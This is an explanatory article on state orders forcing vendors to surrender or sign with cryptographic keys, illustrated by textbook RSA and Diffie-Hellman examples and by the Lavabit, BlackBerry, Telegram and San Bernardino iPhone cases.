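# Government compulsion of technology vendors to sign or hand over cryptographic keys

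## Signing keys, decryption keys and what a state can demand

Technology firms hold secret numbers, or keys, that control which software a device will run and who can read the data on it. Police want that control so they can read a suspect's messages or open a locked phone, and trade officials want it so they can keep a rival country's equipment from getting new software. They often use a court order, a secret notice or an export rule against the firm that holds the key instead of trying to break the cryptography. In 2013 the US government demanded the key of the email provider Lavabit, and in 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple sign software for a locked iPhone. The effect of such an order depends on which key it concerns, what the firm must do with it, and how many devices or accounts rely on it.

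### Public and secret keys

For most of its history, encryption required the sender and recipient to share a secret key, which one had to get to the other by a safe route, such as a courier. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* took up two obstacles to doing business over a network. Strangers had no safe way to agree on a key over an open line, and nobody had a digital replacement for the signature on a paper contract. Two years later, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* described a scheme that deals with both, known as RSA after their initials. Each user has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret, and the published key does not reveal the secret one.

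The scheme works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. The owner picks two such primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. The public key consists of n and a number e. The secret key is a number d such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who knows p and q can quickly work out d. Everyone else sees only n and e, and the only known general way to find d from them is to split n back into its primes.

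For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, then n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. If e = 3, the secret number d can be 7, since 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than 20.

Suppose someone wants to send the owner the message 4 in secret. The sender raises 4 to the power e, which gives 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. An eavesdropper sees 31. The owner computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message. In this exchange, 7 serves as a decryption key, which turns scrambled data back into readable data.

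Signing uses the same arithmetic in the opposite order. The owner starts with the secret number, computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 33, and publishes the message 4 with the signature 16. Anyone can check the signature with the public key by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and so matches the message. If someone changes the message to 5 on the way, the check still gives 4, which doesn't match. The only secret is the number 7, which now serves as a signing key.

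Firms normally use separate key pairs for decrypting data and signing software. Whoever holds a signing key can produce software that devices will accept, and software running on a phone can usually read whatever the phone's owner can. Some services use end-to-end encryption, so only the users hold the decryption keys and the firm has none to hand over. But the firm, or the app store that distributes its app, still signs the app that does the encrypting.

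### Why real keys are longer, and why firms sign a hash

RSA keys in use today commonly have a modulus n of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. The public factoring record is 896 bits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis set it in September 2026, using Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 35 billion times as much work. That figure is extrapolated from a formula for the best known method, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful.

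The toy scheme has two problems that a longer key does not solve. First, it can only distinguish between messages smaller than n. The message 37 leaves the same remainder as 4 when divided by 33, so the signature 16 would be valid for either. An operating system, read as a single number, has billions of digits. Second, someone who has seen two genuine signatures can produce a third without learning d. The signature on 4 is 16 and the signature on 2 is 29. Their product leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33, and 2 is a valid signature on 8 because 2³ = 8.

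So the signer first runs the software through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files that give the same number, and changing a single character of the software produces a very different hash. The signer pads the hash to the length of n by a standard method and signs the result. This also defeats the multiplication trick, because multiplying padded hashes does not produce the padded hash of any program an attacker could write.

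The belief that the secret key is hard to derive from the public one is well tested but unproven, and recent discoveries have cast some doubt on it. In a press release of 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer schemes that should also withstand quantum computers. AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They did not name the schemes, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

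The NSA told operators which algorithms to look for. From that list, Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the weak spot is 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA with much shorter keys. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reads the list with less confidence because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred other choices. Either way, a state that can compute a firm's secret key from its public key does not need to order the firm to sign anything or hand over the key. Such orders matter until an attack of this kind exists, and after that they matter to states that lack it.

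### How a signed update reaches a device

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip or device, and the vendor can usually replace it by sending a signed update. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a developer who writes the code, a signer who manages the keys and a verifier that checks the signed code. For firmware, a single organisation typically controls all three.

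The developers write the code, and a build system turns it into a package. During testing, they may sign it with test keys, which customers' products do not accept. When the package is ready to ship, one or more approvers examine it and submit it for signing. The signing system checks the approvals and computes the package's hash. The production key is probably stored in a hardware security module, a protected device that computes signatures internally so that staff can request one without seeing the key. The module returns the signature, and the firm attaches it to the package and puts both on its update servers.

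The device then hashes the package it received and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature against that hash. If the signature is valid, the device installs the update. Many devices also refuse any version older than the one they are running, because an old release can have a valid signature and a known flaw.

Signature checks would be pointless if an attacker could replace the public key on the device. To prevent this, the manufacturer fixes a part of the chip, called the root of trust, at the factory. It contains a public key, or the hash of one, and a small program that runs before anything else. When the device powers on, this program checks the signature on the first piece of replaceable software, which then checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, a strict device will not start.

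Vendors usually arrange their keys in layers, with a top-level key that vouches for the keys in everyday use. If someone steals an everyday key, the firm can cancel it and issue another. The top-level key can be harder to replace. Cooper and colleagues advise against making the public key on the device permanent, because if someone stole the matching secret key, the platform would be left vulnerable with no remedy. But a root of trust is hard to tamper with because it is hard to change, and the NSA warns that buyers may find it difficult or impossible to update after purchase. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), which covers security modules in cars, says that an entire fleet depends on strict control of the manufacturer's signing keys. A government that obtained such a key could keep using it as long as the cars stayed on the road.

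Some chips also carry their own signing key for attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of what it is and which firmware it runs, and a remote party checks it. The stakes per key are lower because an attestation key gives its holder the identity of one machine, whereas the vendor's key works on every machine that accepts the vendor's software. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, guesses that extracting a secret key from a TPM, the security chip in an ordinary computer, costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars.

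### Why a device cannot detect a forced signature

The device checks only the software, the signature and the public key, so the signer's reasons don't affect the result. In the toy example, the message 4 and the secret number 7 give 16 whether the owner signs willingly, the owner signs under a court order, or a thief signs with the stolen key. According to a NIST (2018) bulletin on the white paper, a signature does identify who controlled the code at the time of signing.

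Even a valid signature can mislead. Thales, which sells signing equipment, recounts how attackers got into the build process of the software firm SolarWinds, which then unknowingly signed their malware with its own production key. Every customer's check correctly passed because the signature was genuine.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) raises the possibility that governments might coerce vendors into signing compromised updates and sending them to particular users. It proposes that a group of independent witnesses add their own signatures to each update, and that devices refuse any update without those signatures. The witnesses would know that an update existed, though not why the vendor had signed it, so it would be hard to send one person a special version in secret. A government could order the vendor to remove the requirement, but doing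 so would take an update that the witnesses would see. The vendor has to build this system in before any order arrives. Without it, customers depend on the vendor's willingness to object and on what the law lets the vendor disclose.

### Four kinds of order

A *key handover* order requires the firm to give the state a copy of the key. *Compelled signing* leaves the key with the firm but requires the firm to sign software the state chooses. A *capability order* requires the firm to build or keep a standing ability to carry out later requests. A *withholding order* forbids the firm from supplying updates, licences or services to certain customers.

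| Order | Who holds the key afterwards | Which customers it exposes | Whether the firm sees each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key handover | The firm and the state | Everyone who relies on that key | No |
| Compelled signing | The firm | One device or a whole product line, depending on the software | It sees each signature, but perhaps not each installation |
| Capability order | The firm | Potentially every user of the service | Yes, if its own staff carry out the requests |
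| Withholding order | The firm | Every customer the rule covers | Yes, since the firm does the refusing |

Key handover is the bluntest of these. Cooper and colleagues recommend that firms log each use of a signing key and review the logs for anything odd, but a state with its own copy can sign on its own machines without leaving an entry. This puts the state in a similar position to someone who has stolen the key. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) finds that whoever recovers a leaked app-signing key and its passwords can forge updates that pass every signature check in the Android system. The state must still write working software and get it onto the target's device, which is hard without the vendor's help. A decryption key is simpler to use. If one key protects all of a firm's customers, an order about one suspect exposes everyone's data, possibly including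 traffic that an agency recorded years earlier. Services can reduce the risk to old traffic by using a new temporary key for each session and then deleting it. Copying any key also raises the risk of theft, because the key is then stored in more than one place.

When a state compels a firm to sign software, the way engineers write that software determines which devices it can run on. They can include one device's serial number in the code so that it runs only on that device. The signature covers the number, so changing it makes the signature invalid. If they leave the number out, anyone who obtains the signed file can use it on every device of that model. Each new piece of software needs a new signature, so the firm learns of each new demand and can contest it in court. A device will run the signed software whether the firm or the state wrote it, but whether the firm must write the software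 or only sign it may matter a great deal to a judge.

A capability order applies before the state has identified a particular suspect. It may require the firm to keep a decryption key that it would rather not have, which rules out end-to-end encryption for the data concerned, or to build a tool that it can later use on a named account. The change affects the whole service even if the state only ever asks about a handful of people, and an intruder who finds the tool would not be limited to those people. If the firm's employees process each request, they can count the requests and refuse unlawful ones, although a secrecy rule may stop them from telling anyone, but if officials connect directly, the firm may see very little. A capability order can also involve compelled signing, since changing devices that customers already have requires a signed update.

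A withholding order instead stops a vendor from signing updates or renewing licences. Customers are harmed by unpatched flaws and expired licences, not by the state reading their data or installing software. The order is effective because a device that accepts only the vendor's signature, a check meant to keep attackers out, cannot install a fix from anyone else. This applies to AI chips as well as phones, wherever only the vendor can sign the firmware. The order does not itself switch devices off, and a device that needs no regular renewal will keep running its last signed version, flaws included, until the hardware fails.

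## Orders to hand over a key: Lavabit, BlackBerry and Telegram

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, a small Dallas email provider that promoted its privacy and had more than 400,000 users. In August 2013 he gave the FBI the secret keys that protected its users' connections and closed the service the same day. Few key handovers have left such a full public record. Lavabit appealed, and both sides filed long briefs. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*, the trial court unsealed redacted versions of its file in 2016 and lifted the last orders barring Levison from discussing the case.

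### From one user's metadata to the keys

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013), the FBI found in June 2013 that the target of an investigation had a Lavabit account. The court sealed the target's name, but Motherboard believes the target was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA documents to the press. The first demands were routine. On 8 June the FBI served a subpoena for billing and subscriber details, and on 10 June prosecutors obtained a court order for further account records.

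On 28 June a magistrate judge authorised a pen/trap device on Lavabit's system for 60 days. Such a device records metadata: who wrote to the account, whom the user wrote to, when, and from which internet address the user logged in. It is not allowed to record the text of the messages. The order also required Lavabit to give the FBI the information and technical help needed to install and use the device.

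Lavabit encrypted its connections with customers, so the device alone would have collected scrambled data. When agents visited Levison that day, he told them he would not comply because he did not want to defeat his own system. Within hours the judge issued a second order, this time for unencrypted data. The FBI then spent eleven days trying to talk to him. On 11 July prosecutors issued a grand jury subpoena for the encryption keys. When agents first tried to deliver it, they saw him leave by the back of his apartment and drive away. Prosecutors later withdrew the subpoena.

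Two days later Levison offered instead to write code to record the target's login times, internet address and email headers (the To, From and Date lines and a few others) and pass them to the FBI himself. He wanted $2,000 for the work and would deliver the data at the end of the 60 days, or earlier if his schedule allowed. Daily delivery would cost another $1,500. Prosecutors replied that they needed the data in real time and that it wasn't clear his price counted as reasonable expenses.

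On 16 July they obtained a search warrant for everything needed to decrypt the target's communications, including the keys. Levison appeared in court in Virginia the same day without a lawyer and told Judge Claude Hilton that he would accept the device but would not give up the keys. The FBI installed the device, which, as expected, could not separate the target's traffic from the rest of the encrypted stream. On 1 August Hilton refused to cancel the warrant and gave Lavabit until five o'clock the next afternoon to comply.

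Levison met that deadline with an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The FBI complained that it would have to enter 2,560 characters by hand, according to Techdirt's *Lavabit Tried Giving The Feds Its SSL Key In 11 Pages*. On 5 August Hilton imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until the keys arrived in electronic form. On 7 August Levison left a disk with working keys at the FBI's Dallas office and shut Lavabit down, so there were no new connections for the FBI to decrypt.

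### Why one key exposed everyone

Lavabit used two layers of encryption. One protected the messages stored on its servers, and paying customers could unlock theirs with a password. The other used TLS, the standard protocol for secure web and email connections, to protect data travelling between the customer and the server. The FBI wanted the TLS keys, which the court papers call SSL keys, after the protocol's older name.

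Judge Agee (2014) later explained for the appeals court in *In Re* that Lavabit had only five TLS key pairs, one for each mail protocol it supported, and all its customers shared these keys. Sharing keys among customers was normal; *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Appellant* (2013), which the digital rights group filed on Lavabit's side, points out that Facebook protected some 1.26 billion users with a single key.

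The keys also exposed far more than the metadata the FBI had permission to collect. Message text, card numbers and passwords all travelled over the same connections. A customer's password unlocked their stored mail, so anyone with the TLS keys could get past both the connection encryption and the storage encryption. Lavabit had advertised that even its own staff couldn't read stored messages, but that depended on the server discarding each password after use. Marlinspike, in *A critique of Lavabit*, supported Levison's legal defence but asked how a service supposedly unable to read its users' mail could be in this position.

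### How forward secrecy limits the damage

In 2013 most secure connections began with RSA key exchange. The browser generated a random secret for the session, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server. Both sides then used the secret to encrypt everything else. Anyone who had recorded the session and later got hold of the server's private key could decrypt the secret and then the whole session.

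Forward secrecy removes this risk by giving each session a fresh key that never crosses the network. It relies on Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a secret over an open line. Suppose the prime 23 and the base 5 are public. The server picks 3 at random, computes 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The browser picks 7 at random, computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The server then raises 17 to the power 3, and the browser raises 10 to the power 7. After dividing by 23, both have the remainder 14, which they use as the session key. An eavesdropper has seen only 10 and 17. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer has no known practical way to work out the shared key from the two that were sent. Both sides delete their random numbers when the session ends.

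The server still uses its long-term TLS key to sign the 10, so that the browser can check that it came from the real server and not an impostor. Because the key is now used for signing instead of decryption, a stolen or surrendered copy can no longer decrypt old recordings.

The surrendered key lets its holder impersonate the server. An agency that can intercept a connection as it happens can send the browser its own temporary number, signed with that key. It can then open a second connection to the real server and read the traffic while passing it between the two. This works against any customer, but the agency has to do it live, one connection at a time. A device that only listens, like a normal pen/trap, would not be enough.

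Few sites used forward secrecy when the FBI came to Lavabit. Netcraft's *SSL* notes that the technique dates from 1992 but that most secure sites still did not use it some twenty years later, and EFF also called it rare in practice. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, changed this by dropping RSA key exchange, and RapidSSLonline's *A look at perfect forward secrecy in SSL with TLS 1.3* describes fresh Diffie-Hellman keys as mandatory. Some gaps remain, since a browser that reconnects can send its first data under a key saved from the earlier session. Aviram (2025), in *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2*, proposed retiring RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 too.

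Prosecutors had told the court that Lavabit could replace its keys once the surveillance ended, and that a new one might cost $100. Replacing a key stops impersonation. GoDaddy, the company that vouched for Lavabit's keys, took a similar step in October 2013, when it revoked them after learning of the handover. Dark Reading's *GoDaddy Cancels Lavabit's Crypto Key* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that industry rules left it no choice. But neither step protects traffic recorded earlier without forward secrecy. Lavabit warned in its *Brief of Appellant* (2013) that the government could still decrypt whatever it had already intercepted.

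### Did the FBI need the keys?

The statute on pen/trap devices obliges providers to help, and the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a device has not really been installed if it cannot tell one customer's traffic from another's. Lavabit answered that this duty covered installing the device, not making it useful. It also argued that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let the government take a key to every customer's mail. The second argument is better than the first, because Lavabit treated the statute's two assistance clauses as identical, but the one on incoming messages expressly mentions the device's "operation" as well as its installation.

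Prosecutors also said they had tried a less intrusive approach. They wrote that agents are usually happy to let a provider collect the data with its own equipment, and that Levison could have done so from the first day. His offer to do so came fifteen days late. On 1 August his lawyer told the court that the coding, which had not begun, would take a week to a week and a half. Agee added that the government could not have checked the accuracy of data from a man so hostile to it.

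This is a fair account of Levison's conduct, but it weakens the claim that the keys were technically necessary. Lavabit estimated that a targeted trace would take twenty to forty hours to program. *Lavabit and how law enforcement access might be done in the future*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, argues that Lavabit could certainly have built one for the right price and that neither side seems to have negotiated seriously. A court could have ordered Levison to write the code by a deadline and fined him if he missed it, so the keys were necessary only if nobody could make him do the work or trust him to do it honestly.

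Protecting the other customers' data was the harder problem. The government promised that its equipment would filter out their data electronically before any person saw it, which Hilton found reasonable. Prosecutors added that reading that data would have been a crime, and that courts do not cancel warrants because an officer might break the law. EFF replied that a promise in a legal filing was no substitute for limits written into the warrant. Without those limits, it argued, this was a general warrant, which allows the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Lavabit compared the demand to requiring a hotel's master key in order to search one guest's room, and the government answered that this hotel had a master key but no separate room keys.

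That was true of Lavabit in 2013, but it is less true of a service with forward secrecy, where each session has its own key. Gordon Mohr, in a comment on CITP's *A Court Order is an Insider Attack*, suggested that a provider could comply by saving only the target's temporary keys and handing them over. The provider would have to change its software to do this, which brings the demand closer to a capability order, but its other customers would keep their protection.

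The ACLU (2013), a civil liberties group, argued that the order placed an unreasonable burden on Lavabit. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge order a phone company to help install a pen register, but said that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties. The phone company already used such devices for its own purposes, and helping took little effort. The ACLU argued that security was Lavabit's only selling point against large free competitors, and that the order took it away. Lavabit also had no duty to make its service easy to tap, because Congress had exempted email providers when it imposed that duty on phone companies in 1994.

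The government replied that a business model built on refusing court orders deserves no special protection. It also noted that Lavabit had promised in its privacy policy to obey such orders, and that Levison never told the trial court he would have to close the company. He had asked for permission to replace the keys afterwards if he lost, which suggests he then thought the company could survive.

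It is hard to judge whether handing over the key would have put Lavabit out of business. The ACLU gave the example of Hushmail, a Canadian encrypted email service that secretly captured several users' passwords under a court order. By the ACLU's account, the news ruined Hushmail's reputation for security but the company stayed in business, though that order had exposed only the users it targeted. The day after Lavabit closed, Silent Circle shut its own encrypted email service without having received any order. CryptoSeal, which ran private network connections, shut down that October and cited the case. The Lavabit order therefore affected other firms, but their owners chose to close, and a larger company with other products might have carried on.

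### What the appeals court decided

On 16 April 2014 three judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, unanimously upheld the contempt finding, mainly because Lavabit had not raised its argument in time. On appeal its lawyers argued that the pen/trap statute gave the court no power to demand keys. In the trial court Levison had said only that handing them over would compromise all the secure communications on his network. Judge Agee, who wrote the opinion, read this as a statement of personal preference, not a challenge to the court's authority. Lavabit's lawyer had also conceded at the August hearing that the government was entitled to the information.

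In that circuit, a party who raises a new argument in a civil appeal must show at least that the trial judge made a plain error, meaning one that is obvious under existing law. The court treated the point as abandoned because Lavabit never tried to show this. It also refused to make an exception for a case of great public concern, or for the fact that Levison had sometimes appeared without a lawyer.

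The contempt finding rested on two separate grounds, the pen/trap order and the warrant. The first was enough to support it, so the judges did not rule on the second. They left open whether the pen/trap statute or a warrant for stored records can be used to obtain encryption keys, whether either use would violate the Fourth Amendment, and whether the burden on Lavabit was excessive. *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*, a Just Security comment from the same day, found little in the opinion to suggest how the court would have ruled on a properly argued challenge.

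The ruling therefore shows only that a firm can be fined for refusing to hand over a key while an order is in force, and that a firm contesting the order must raise all its objections immediately. It does not establish that such orders are lawful, although the Justice Department cited the case in its dispute with Apple two years later.

### BlackBerry's global key

Lavabit knew that the government had its keys. In Canada, however, police read messages between BlackBerry phones for about two years before the public learned that they could.

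BlackBerry scrambled consumer messages with a single secret key, which it put in every handset at the factory. TLS, by contrast, uses a key pair. Business customers could set their own key. Any BlackBerry could in principle decrypt a consumer message meant for another, and only the network's addressing kept messages from reaching the wrong handset. Canada's signals intelligence agency warned government staff about this weakness in 2011.

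In April 2016 Vice News reported on court papers from a Montreal case about the 2011 killing of Salvatore Montagna, a Mafia figure. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had intercepted and decrypted around a million messages between 2010 and 2012 during Project Clemenza. A police server in Ottawa imitated the phone each message was meant for and decrypted the message with the right key. Prosecutors accepted in court that the police had the global key.

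Prosecutors fought for about two years to avoid revealing how the police had got the key. The defendants then pleaded guilty, which ended the dispute before the full answer came out. The obvious explanation is that BlackBerry helped. John Chen, then its chief executive, wrote after the report that technology firms should comply with reasonable requests for lawful access, and that BlackBerry had stood by this principle. He did not say that it had handed over the key, and no order for the key has become public. The police or another agency might also have extracted the key from a phone, since every consumer handset contained a copy.

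So the case is poor evidence of what a court can compel, but it shows how long a shared key can remain useful. The police still needed individual warrants to intercept messages, but the same key worked on everybody, so they did not have to go back to BlackBerry for each new suspect. BlackBerry could not easily have replaced the key, because until it had updated every phone, those with the old key could not have read messages from those with the new one.

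### Telegram, the FSB and *Podchasov v. Russia*

The Russian government demanded keys that Telegram said it did not have. Under laws from 2016, messaging services in Russia must store users' communications and give the security services whatever they need to decrypt them. In July 2017 the FSB, the domestic security service, ordered Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt communications for six phone numbers whose users it suspected of terrorism-related activity.

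Telegram holds the keys to ordinary chats, which it stores on its servers, but not to its optional "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted. Telegram said that the six users had turned on secret chats and that it could not comply without building a backdoor that would weaken the encryption for everyone. If so, the FSB's demand for information about six people was in practice a capability order, because Telegram would have had to redesign the service before it could hand anything over.

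In October 2017 a Moscow court fined Telegram 800,000 roubles, then about $14,000. Telegram still refused to hand over keys, and in April 2018 another Moscow court ordered internet providers to block it. Telegram moved its traffic to IP addresses at Amazon and Google, and the Russian regulator blocked millions of them. The blocks disrupted unrelated shops and businesses, while most users could still reach Telegram. The regulator lifted the block in June 2020, citing the founder's willingness to act against terrorism and extremism. Neither side announced any handover of keys.

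Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, had meanwhile challenged the FSB's order with 34 others. Russian courts dismissed the case, ruling that the order did not affect the challengers' rights because none of the six numbers was theirs. Podchasov took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in February 2024.

The court held that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life in three ways. The law required services to store everyone's communications, not just those of suspects. It gave the security services access without adequate safeguards against abuse. And the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because a service could apparently meet it only by weakening the encryption for all its users. The judges pointed to other ways to investigate that leave the encryption intact, such as examining a suspect's seized device.

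Lavabit and EFF had made a similar argument in Virginia, but the appeals court did not rule on it. The European court's ruling on decryption concerns services that lack the keys. It does not directly settle whether a European state may demand a key that a firm already holds, as Lavabit did, although the harm to uninvolved users would be an obvious argument against such an order. Russia was unlikely to comply with the ruling. It had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and its parliament had already passed a law against carrying out the court's newer judgments. The ruling has more practical force in the 46 countries still bound by the convention, including the United Kingdom.

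## Orders to sign software: Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 others in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5C in a car that Farook had used. The phone belonged to his employer, the county's public health department. The FBI had a warrant and the department's consent to search it, but nobody alive knew the passcode.

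Investigators had copies of Farook's online backups. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the latest dated from 19 October, six weeks before the attack, and phone company records showed that he had used the phone to contact Malik after that. On 16 February 2016, prosecutors asked a federal court in California to order Apple to help. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the order the same day, without hearing from Apple first. Unlike Lavabit, Apple would keep its keys, but it would have to write and sign software for the FBI.

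### The three functions

An iPhone derives the key to its encrypted data from the passcode and a secret number fixed in the phone at the factory. The phone needs both, according to an FBI declaration reprinted in HackerNoon's *The FBI Knocking on Apple's Door*. The FBI therefore had to guess the passcode on the phone itself and could not copy the encrypted data to a faster computer and guess there.

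Two features of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, made it hard for the FBI to guess the passcode. Users could set the phone to destroy key material after ten wrong guesses, making the data permanently unreadable, and the FBI could not tell whether Farook had done so. iOS also made users wait after repeated mistakes, from a minute after the fifth wrong guess to an hour after the ninth. Neither feature was part of the encryption, so different software could remove them.

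The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) lists three functions that Apple had to provide. The software had to bypass or disable the auto-erase feature, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically rather than by hand, through the phone's port or a wireless connection, and add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware required.

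Apple had deliberately made the key calculation slow, at about 80 milliseconds per try. A user does not notice this delay, but it adds up over many guesses. Trying all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes would take about 800 seconds.

| Passcode | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | About 13 minutes |
| 6 digits | 1,000,000 | About 22 hours |
| 6 lower-case letters and digits | About 2.18 billion | About 5.5 years |

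On average, a search finds the right passcode after trying half the possibilities. Farook's passcode was numeric, so the FBI could expect to find it within a day unless he had picked an unusually long one. The same software would have been nearly useless against a passcode of six random letters and digits. The order left the encryption intact and was useful only because most people choose short passcodes.

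Pym's order suggested a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave the operating system and Farook's data unchanged. Apple could load the file at its own premises and let the FBI test passcodes remotely, in which case the file would never leave the company. Apple could also use another method if the government agreed. It had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

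### One signature for one phone

Programs that did much of this already existed for older iPhones. But the root of trust in Farook's phone would have rejected those programs, and any software the FBI wrote itself, unless Apple had signed it.

The order also required Apple to code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it would load only on that phone. Apple's update system already worked this way. According to a 10 March brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (2016), Apple's server adds the phone's identifier, called an ECID, to each copy of the operating system before signing it. Since changing the identifier would invalidate the signature, prosecutors concluded that even a stolen copy of the file would not work on other phones.

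Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had compared the software in a public letter to a key to "hundreds of millions of locks". He was wrong about the signed file, which would run on only one phone, but he had a point about the work behind it, because most of the effort would go into writing the software. To open a second phone of the same type, Apple would only need to change the device identifier and sign again. Tying the file to one device would therefore protect other customers from thieves but not from further court orders.

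More such orders were likely. In its motion to cancel the order, excerpted by the BrokeAndBroker blog in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), Apple noted that the Manhattan district attorney had 155 to 160 devices he wanted opened and that officials in Sacramento had well over 100. James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in future cases. A steady flow of orders would also have increased the security risk. Apple could closely supervise a single signature and then destroy the file, but for hundreds of phones it would need a standing process, with more staff able to request signatures on software that defeats the passcode limits.

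### The All Writs Act test

No statute required phone makers to help the police open a locked phone, so prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other orders, in this case the search warrant. The leading case was *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the pen register ruling that Lavabit's supporters had also cited. The FBI needed the company's help to record dialled numbers because its agents could not find a place to attach their equipment without alerting the gambling suspects. In upholding the order, the Supreme Court considered whether the company was too far removed from the case, whether the order imposed an undue burden on it, and whether its help was necessary.

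The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Apple was closely enough connected to the case to be ordered to help, because it had designed and sold the phone, still owned the software on it, and had set it up to run only software that Apple had signed. The department's March brief added that the phone had sent a backup to Apple's servers as recently as October. The department also argued that the All Writs Act was not limited to public utilities, since courts had used it against a credit card company and a landlord.

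Apple (2016) replied on 15 March that suspects had been using the phone company's lines for a crime in progress, whereas Apple did not own or possess Farook's phone and the crime had ended months earlier. In the credit card and landlord cases, the police were still looking for fugitives. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2016) also stressed that Apple neither possessed nor controlled the information sought. Apple warned that, on the government's theory, any maker that stayed connected to its products after sale would be tied to its customers' conduct forever.

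That warning fairly describes the theory but does not show that the theory is wrong. Only Apple could change the software that was blocking the search, which is a closer connection than merely having made the phone. Any vendor whose devices accept only software it has signed has the same connection, including some chipmakers.

The question of burden was more complicated. Techdirt quotes Apple's estimate that six to ten engineers and other employees would have to spend most of their time on the project for two to four weeks. That is at most 40 person-weeks, less than one employee's working year. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and took in over $200 billion a year, and that the government had offered to pay reasonable costs. The labour alone was clearly not an undue burden for Apple.

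Apple's better argument was that no court had ever used the Act to make a company build software. Prosecutors answered with *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 ruling by the federal appeals court above Pym's, in which a phone company had to program twelve computers to trace calls. They also cited a similar case from another appeals court. Citing the records of both cases, Apple pointed out that in *Mountain Bell* a technician did the programming by entering commands on a teletypewriter, and that in the other case it took less than a minute. Both companies already traced calls for their own purposes, such as finding faults.

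Prosecutors had written in a footnote that the tracing programs must have taken longer to develop than to enter. That is probably true, but the phone companies had done that work for themselves, before any court order. Apple had the stronger argument on this point, because courts in the older cases had ordered companies to use an ability they already had, while Pym's order required Apple to create one.

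The two sides also disagreed about which harms a judge may consider. Apple wanted the court to consider that more orders would follow, that foreign governments would ask for the same tool, and that the tool might be stolen. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the Supreme Court knew in 1977 that the phone company would face more orders and still considered only the one before it. It said pressure from foreign governments came from Apple's decision to do business abroad. China had asked for information on more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015, and Apple had produced data 74% of the time.

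Apple cited *Plum Creek* (1979), in which the same appeals court refused to let safety inspectors make a lumber company's workers wear monitoring devices, partly because the devices might cause accidents. Prosecutors said that case was about physical danger to workers, and that the devices were merely convenient for the inspectors. The ruling suggests that a court may consider possible future harm, but it doesn't settle whether that includes harm to a company's customers from other people's later demands.

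Prosecutors also accused Apple of protecting its brand. Apple replied that it had run about 1,800 advertisements worldwide since October 2014 and that none had promoted an ability to block police requests. It said it objected to the task itself. The Supreme Court had noted in 1977 that recording dialled numbers was not "offensive" to a phone company that regularly did so for its own purposes. Apple, by contrast, had never built software to defeat its own passcode protections and said it would find doing so offensive.

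To show that the order was necessary, prosecutors wrote that Apple and FBI technicians had discussed four other methods and found that none would work. One was to make the phone send a new backup to Apple's servers, but this was impossible because the county had reset the account's password within hours of the attack. Apple blamed the authorities for the lost opportunity. The government said a backup would have failed anyway, because the phone was off when agents found it and a restarted iPhone does not back itself up until someone enters the passcode.

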